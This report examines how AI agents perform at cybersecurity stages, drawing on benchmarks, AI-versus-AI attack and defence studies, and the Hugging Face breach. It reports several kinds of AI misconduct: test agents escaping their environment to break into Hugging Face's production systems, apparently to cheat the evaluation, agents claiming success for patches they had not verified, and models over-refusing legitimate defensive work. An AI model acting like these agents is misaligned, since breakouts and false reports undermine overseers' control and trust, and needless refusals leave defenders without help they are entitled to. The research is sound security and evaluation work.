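| Stage | Check during the work | Cheap failures | One success is enough | Information within reach | Short chain | No reacting opponent | Plenty of practice |
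|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | No | Yes (j) | For an attacker | Partly (j) | Yes (j) | Partly (j) | Yes (j) |
| Finding flaws that cause a crash | Yes | Yes | For an attacker | Partly | Partly (j) | Yes | Yes (j) |
| Exploitation | Yes | Partly (j) | Yes | Partly | No | Partly (j) | Partly (j) |
| Moving through a network | Partly | Partly (j) | Yes | No | No | No, if someone is watching | Partly (j) |
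| Patching a known crash | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes (j) |
| Alert triage | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly (j) | No (j) |
| Investigation and threat hunting | No | Partly (j) | No | Partly | No | Partly (j) | No (j) |
| Containment and clean-up | No | No | No | Partly | Partly (j) | No | No (j) |

Every entry in the practice column is a judgement, because AI companies do not publish full lists of the tasks they train on. The column on low-consequence failures depends on the setting. An attacker working on a private copy of a program can fail as often as the budget allows, while a failure on the company's live server might set off an alert.

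The number of "yes" cells is a poor predictor of how easy a task is, because one property can matter more than several others. Moving through a network has only one "yes", but GPT-6.2 Astra did it reliably on Zero Energy, where nobody was watching and the budget was large.

### Do easy tasks look easy because they are the ones people test?

Wei notes that almost all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years were easy to verify, and that hard-to-verify benchmarks would have trouble becoming popular. If so, the benchmarks solved so far include few tasks that are hard to verify and are weak evidence of how agents would do on them, which weakens the support for his own argument.

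*Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, argues that vulnerability discovery and exploitation attract attention because their results are clear-cut. Public tests neglect triage, investigation, threat hunting and writing new detection rules, it argues, because these are harder to score. CrowdStrike cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability and the rest began in other ways, such as with a stolen password. CrowdStrike adds that test questions leak into training data, so a high score may reflect familiarity with the test.

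SentinelLABS reaches a similar conclusion from four defensive and general security benchmarks. It considers Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench the most realistic for security operations, because an agent must search 57 tables of logs covering 44 days and eight attacks. The average score was 0.249 out of 1, and the best was 0.368. The multiple-choice tests skip what SentinelLABS considers the hardest part of an analyst's job, because someone has already chosen the right question and gathered the evidence. None of the four benchmarks measures how quickly a team detects or contains an attack.

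Both companies sell security products, and CrowdStrike says public tests lack the data it has from its own customers, so both benefit if buyers distrust public scores. But researchers with no such product supply some of the same evidence. Lbath and colleagues, whose team includes staff from the US standards agency NIST, limited their review to four tasks whose results people can check. They left out social engineering and network configuration because those had no comparable check. Of the four tasks, repair was the least measured.

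The selection of tasks for CyberGym-E2E shows how this can affect a score. Shi and colleagues started with roughly 2,800 past flaws and kept 615 for the first version, after removing flaws with unclear repair records, programs that would not build and projects with poor tests. These filters make the scoring more trustworthy, but they also favour software on which an agent can easily check its work. The benchmark's high patching scores may therefore overestimate how well agents would patch old software with no tests.

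Scoring methods can't explain all of the differences between stages. A triage verdict in ALERT-BENCH is as clear-cut as a captured flag, since the agent either escalates an alert or dismisses it, yet every simple approach that Tsegai and colleagues tried missed at least 40% of the attacks. Training is harder to rule out as an explanation, because agents trained mainly on puzzles and code would be weak at triage even if triage were no harder to learn.

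The two explanations also have a common cause, because a task that is easy to check is easier to do, to test and to train on. High scores on such tasks therefore support both. The CyberSOCEval result is ambiguous for the same reason. Longer reasoning may have failed to help either because the models lacked training in security analysis or because they had no way to check their reasoning.

Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time:

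- **Change the check and keep the model.** In a triage test, the agent could ask a simulated account owner whether a login was theirs. In a patching test, the researchers could stop the same agent from running the program. If triage scores rose sharply and patching scores fell sharply, the check would matter in its own right.
- **Change the training and keep the task.** A developer could train a model on labelled alerts from many companies and test it at companies it had never seen, with no check during the work. A large gain would support the explanation that agents lack practice.
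- **Predict before testing.** Researchers could use the seven properties to predict scores on jobs that few public tests cover, such as writing detection rules, and publish the predictions first. Accurate predictions would be hard to explain by past attention to those jobs.

Without any further training, GPT-4.1 missed far fewer attacks in the AIDA harness than in any of the simple approaches, so a lack of training can't fully explain its first scores. But AIDA's instructions closely matched the attacks in that test, and a model with more training might not have needed those instructions.

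## Why does the same task become easy or hard in another setting?

It is harder for an agent to repair the furniture company's photo reader on the live server with an intruder already inside than on a test copy, even though the faulty code is the same. A bad repair to the live server closes the shop, the intruder may act before the agent finishes, and the model's provider may block a request that contains the intruder's commands.

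### Patching a machine that has to stay up

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches between pairs of AI agent teams on a Hack The Box contest platform. Each team got an identical vulnerable Linux machine and had 15 minutes to protect it while breaking into the other team's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, May 2025). The attacker started with only the address of the opposing machine, while the defender could log in to its own machine as administrator.

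The matches gave 46 attempts each at attack and defence. The table compares the defenders' success rate, under three definitions of success, with the rate at which attackers got in. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this wide if attack and defence were equally likely to succeed.

| Result | Successes out of 46 | Rate | Probability of the gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% | – |
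| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 2% |
| Defender patched a flaw and the service stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% | 81% |
| The same, and no intruder got in | 7 | 15.2% | 21% |

The defenders led only when a patch alone counted as a successful defence. Balassone and colleagues interpret the two lower rows as showing that attack and defence were nearly equal, but 46 attempts are too few to establish that. Under the strictest definition, the results are consistent with anything from a 4-point lead for the defenders to a 30-point lead for the attackers.

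The individual match results also make the defenders' lead in the second row less convincing. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines the defender had patched and 5 of the 21 it had not. Some patches may have come too late or fixed only one of several flaws. An obvious flaw also helps both sides, so the machines that were easiest to patch may have been the easiest to enter.

Balassone and colleagues attribute much of the lost availability to defenders changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. Of the 25 patched machines, 14 lost some availability, as did 7 of the 21 unpatched ones. Patching therefore can't be the whole cause, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

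Coding benchmarks would miss this kind of damage. They run the program's own tests after a patch, and the photo reader would pass its tests even if the agent had locked every administrator out of the server.

The contest has several weaknesses as a guide to current agents. Sonnet 4 is old, and people sometimes had to steer the agents away from mistakes. Fifteen minutes is short for an attack, so the time limit may have hurt attackers more than defenders. Most of the researchers work for or with Alias Robotics, which makes the harness. Hack The Box closed the platform in June 2025, so nobody can repeat the matches there.

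### Five imitated hacking groups on two networks

In *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026), the same research group gave attackers and defenders much more time. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to imitate one of five well-documented hacking groups linked to governments: APT28, APT29 and APT44 from Russia, APT41 from China, and Lazarus from North Korea. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model from Alias Robotics. It had 30 minutes to prepare before the attacker arrived, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

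One cyber range imitated a technology company's office network, with about 20 machines. The other, which the researchers call the military range, had about 15 machines belonging to a healthcare provider and a government agency, each behind its own firewalls. The table shows how many machines the attacker gained full control of.

| Group imitated | Enterprise range, Opus 4.6 defending | Enterprise range, alias2-mini defending | Military range, Opus 4.6 defending | Military range, alias2-mini defending |
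|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| APT44 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Lazarus | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers count all ten enterprise runs as compromises. On the military range, they count nine successful defences and one draw, in which the attacker crashed part of the range itself. These labels exaggerate how neatly the results divide. APT44 took two machines in one enterprise run and two in one military run, but the researchers called the first a compromise and the second a defence because the defender's session had already ended. The overall difference is still clear, with 72 machines lost on the enterprise range and two on the military range.

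Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout decided the outcome. Barriers between parts of the military range confined attackers to its outward-facing machines, even when one attacker made more than 50,000 password guesses. On the enterprise range, an attacker that controlled one machine could usually reach others. Many systems there also still had their default logins, including the defenders' monitoring software, which attackers took over in eight of the ten runs.

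The attacker's choice of group to imitate made little difference. All five imitations began with the same scanning and password guessing, and they differed only in the later steps of successful attacks.

The ten military runs are weak evidence that AI defenders are effective. In one of them, the defender never noticed the attacker and still lost nothing. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, an AI attacker with no defender to face needed about 48 hours in total to take the military range and about four hours to take the enterprise range. An attacker with five and a half hours would therefore probably have failed on the military range even without a defender.

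On the enterprise range, the defender did affect how many machines were lost. Opus 4.6 lost 4.6 on average and alias2-mini lost 9.8. Balassone and colleagues attribute most of that gap to alias2-mini not changing the original passwords on security tools before the attack began. Noticing the attacker early made little difference. The quickest detection in the study, after eight minutes, came in the run where the defender lost 12 machines. Defenders also caused some of their own problems, as they had in the contest. One caused five incidents with overly strict settings. Another tried to protect Windows machines with a script that left a readable password behind, which the attacker found and used.

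The comparison between layouts rests on only two networks, however many times agents attacked each one. The ranges also differ in their passwords, software and number of organisations, so the study can't separate the effect of the barriers from that of the unchanged logins. Running the enterprise range again with new passwords would be a simple way to test this. A company chooses both its barriers and its passwords before an attack, and the furniture company could change its passwords in an afternoon.

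The barriers that stopped Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, may not stop newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range in every completed run, although it started inside the network and there was no monitoring.

### Requests that a model refuses

A strong model can fail a task because its provider won't let it try. This is why Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench, and why GPT-5.6 Sol scored much higher there after OpenAI verified the researchers' account. The model may refuse because it was trained to decline some requests, or a separate filter may block the request before or while the model answers.

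Requests for help with defence can look much like requests for help with an attack. An analyst trying to remove a malicious program and a criminal trying to copy it might both ask how it restarts itself every night.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help defenders. It used 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams had made during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which students protect live systems against professional attackers. The models, which dated from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

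Refusals varied widely by type of work. The models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system, which means closing off ways to attack it, and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. They refused 22.7% of requests to assess vulnerabilities, 18.9% of requests to respond to incidents, and none to analyse logs. Ranking defensive tasks by how often an agent succeeds would partly reflect how much each task sounds like an attack.

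The models refused requests more often when students said they had permission. The refusal rate was 21.8% for requests that mentioned the contest or the student's defensive role, and 11.6% for the others. Students may have justified themselves more often when asking for something sensitive, so Campbell and colleagues removed the justification from the refused requests and tried again. The refusal rate for the same group of tasks fell to 13.7%. The justification itself seems to account for most of the gap. The researchers suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because people trying to get around safeguards often make them.

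The study counted vague answers as refusals, which raises its refusal rates. It also tested only single questions from people, who can rephrase them after a refusal. Campbell and colleagues worry more about agents. An agent that meets a refusal halfway through cleaning up a machine might skip the step and report that it had finished. They did not test this, but Shi and colleagues saw agents claim success for patches they had not verified.

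### The response to the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, investigators ran into the same problem in a real case. According to an account by Rob T. Lee, former chief of research at the security training organisation SANS Institute, which published it, OpenAI was running ExploitGym with GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, both set to refuse fewer security tasks. The agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, calls this the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack.

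The responders had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading models through commercial services, but the analysis required submitting large amounts of the attacker's real commands and code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused a large part of the work.

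The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. It used agents to build a timeline, list the logins that the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also meant that the company did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider.

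Students in Campbell and colleagues' study had no trouble getting help with logs, but Hugging Face did. This may be because a question about how to search for failed logins contains nothing alarming, while a log of a live intrusion is full of the intruder's own instructions.

Hugging Face describes the problem as an asymmetry because usage policies bound the responders but not the attacker. When it published this, it did not know which model had attacked it. The attackers were OpenAI's own models, with restrictions that OpenAI had lowered for a test, and a criminal would not normally have had them in that state. The case is therefore good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders, but poor evidence of how much they hinder ordinary attackers. In ExploitGym itself, GPT-5.5 completed no exploits when OpenAI's filters were on. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against such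 measures.

Providers have since tried to screen users instead of requests. Anthropic offers verified users three levels of access, and the lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply. Anthropic says its safeguards block some work by default, such as ransomware development, and that users can't unlock it through the self-service application.

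Lee advises testing an open model before an incident, because requesting exceptions is too slow to serve as a fallback. That is realistic for Hugging Face, which has the hardware and staff. The furniture company would probably do better to apply for verified access in advance and test that it works on old logs.

### What only the company knows

Some tasks depend on facts that aren't recorded anywhere an agent can look. The contest defenders who broke remote login had full control of their machines, but they apparently did not know which settings the scoring depended on. At a company, an agent might similarly not know which program the warehouse needs at six in the morning.

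Knowing more about the organisation can improve alert triage as much as using a better model. With ten real attacks among 10,000 alerts, only about 8% of AIDA's escalations would be real attacks. Suppose the agent is told that 9,000 of the alerts come from a stock-counting program that runs every night, and it can confirm this for each one. That leaves 1,000 alerts, including the ten attacks. With the same error rate on harmless alerts (1.17%), the agent would escalate about 12 of them along with the ten attacks, so about 45% of its escalations would be real. Without that information, its error rate would have to be about ten times lower to get the same result.

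The information can also create a blind spot, because an intruder who steals the stock program's login would produce alerts that the agent has learned to close. Describing the program's normal behaviour narrowly, by machine, hour and action, is safer than trusting everything its account does.

Local knowledge also limits what an attacker's agent can do. The company can create an account that no employee uses and leave its password where an intruder might find it. Staff know to ignore the account, so almost any login with it is a real attack, and an agent can triage the alert easily. Lee recommends using such decoys widely because he says agents can't easily tell them from the real thing. Agents repeatedly set off honeypots on AgentCyberRange, which supports his claim, although those were older models.

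After an attack by agents, even people who know their own systems well can struggle to tell harmless code from malicious code. At Hugging Face, the agents had scattered pieces of benchmark code that looked the same as real tools for hiding an intruder. According to Lee, the team rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies instead of separating the two.

### Answers that the agent already has

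A model that saw a test's answers in training may need no skill to pass it. Some models earned at least half the points on Splunk's nine-year-old investigation contest without seeing any logs. The furniture company's intruder will not be in any model's training data, so a score like that is weak evidence of how well the model would investigate there.

Other kinds of memory do carry over. For example, the success rate nearly doubled when Yang and colleagues put product names back into their test. A remembered fact is useful to the company if it is also true of the company's own systems. That may well be the case for a past weakness in software the company runs, but not for the address of the fictional intruder in a 2017 contest.

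Agents with an internet connection might also look for the answers during a test. Hugging Face's second report on its breach, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), calls the intrusion "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" by stealing the test's solutions. METR, a research group that studied the agents' reasoning, concluded in August that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. In either case, a tester who leaves agents a route to the internet can't be sure that they solved a task through security skill.

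### AI in a working operations centre

The Hugging Face breach also involved AI triage on a live system. The company uses language models to sort its security signals and says this is how it first noticed the intrusion. The second report, as Schneier quotes it, dates the attacker's first recovered action to 9 July and the last to 13 July, about four and a half days later. Hugging Face's disclosure, dated Thursday 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week". So the triage caught the attack, but apparently only after several days.

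Lee says that each of the attacker's early probes was too weak a signal to reach the threshold for escalation. Systems that judge alerts one at a time often have this weakness, and Hugging Face's system seems to have succeeded by linking several signals. The agents had moved through the company's clusters over a weekend, so part of the delay may have come from waiting for a person rather than from the AI's judgement. Afterwards, the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day.

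Hugging Face doesn't say how many alerts its system handles, how many of its escalations are false, or whether it has missed other intrusions. The estimate of hours instead of days is the team's own, and no second team did the work by hand for comparison. People also tend to publish accounts of the intrusions they caught.

SANS Institute's *From Alert to Evidence*, a June 2026 study of agents in forensic triage, describes the usefulness of language models in this work as "still uncertain". It notes that many AI tools can summarise an alert, but that an investigation usually needs more than one static summary.

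Vendors' accuracy figures don't remove the uncertainty, since an agent that dismissed all 10,000 alerts in the example above would be 99.9% accurate.

A controlled trial in a real security operations centre would have to deal with how rare real attacks are. Suppose a centre randomly assigned 20,000 alerts to analysts with an agent and 20,000 to analysts without one. If one alert in 1,000 was a real attack, each group would see only about 20. If one group caught 18 and the other 15, the difference could easily be chance. The centre could get enough cases, and know for certain which ones each group missed, by having a friendly team stage attacks without the analysts' knowledge. Staged attacks may be easier to recognise than real ones, so the trial would be better for comparing the groups than for estimating how many real intrusions either would catch.
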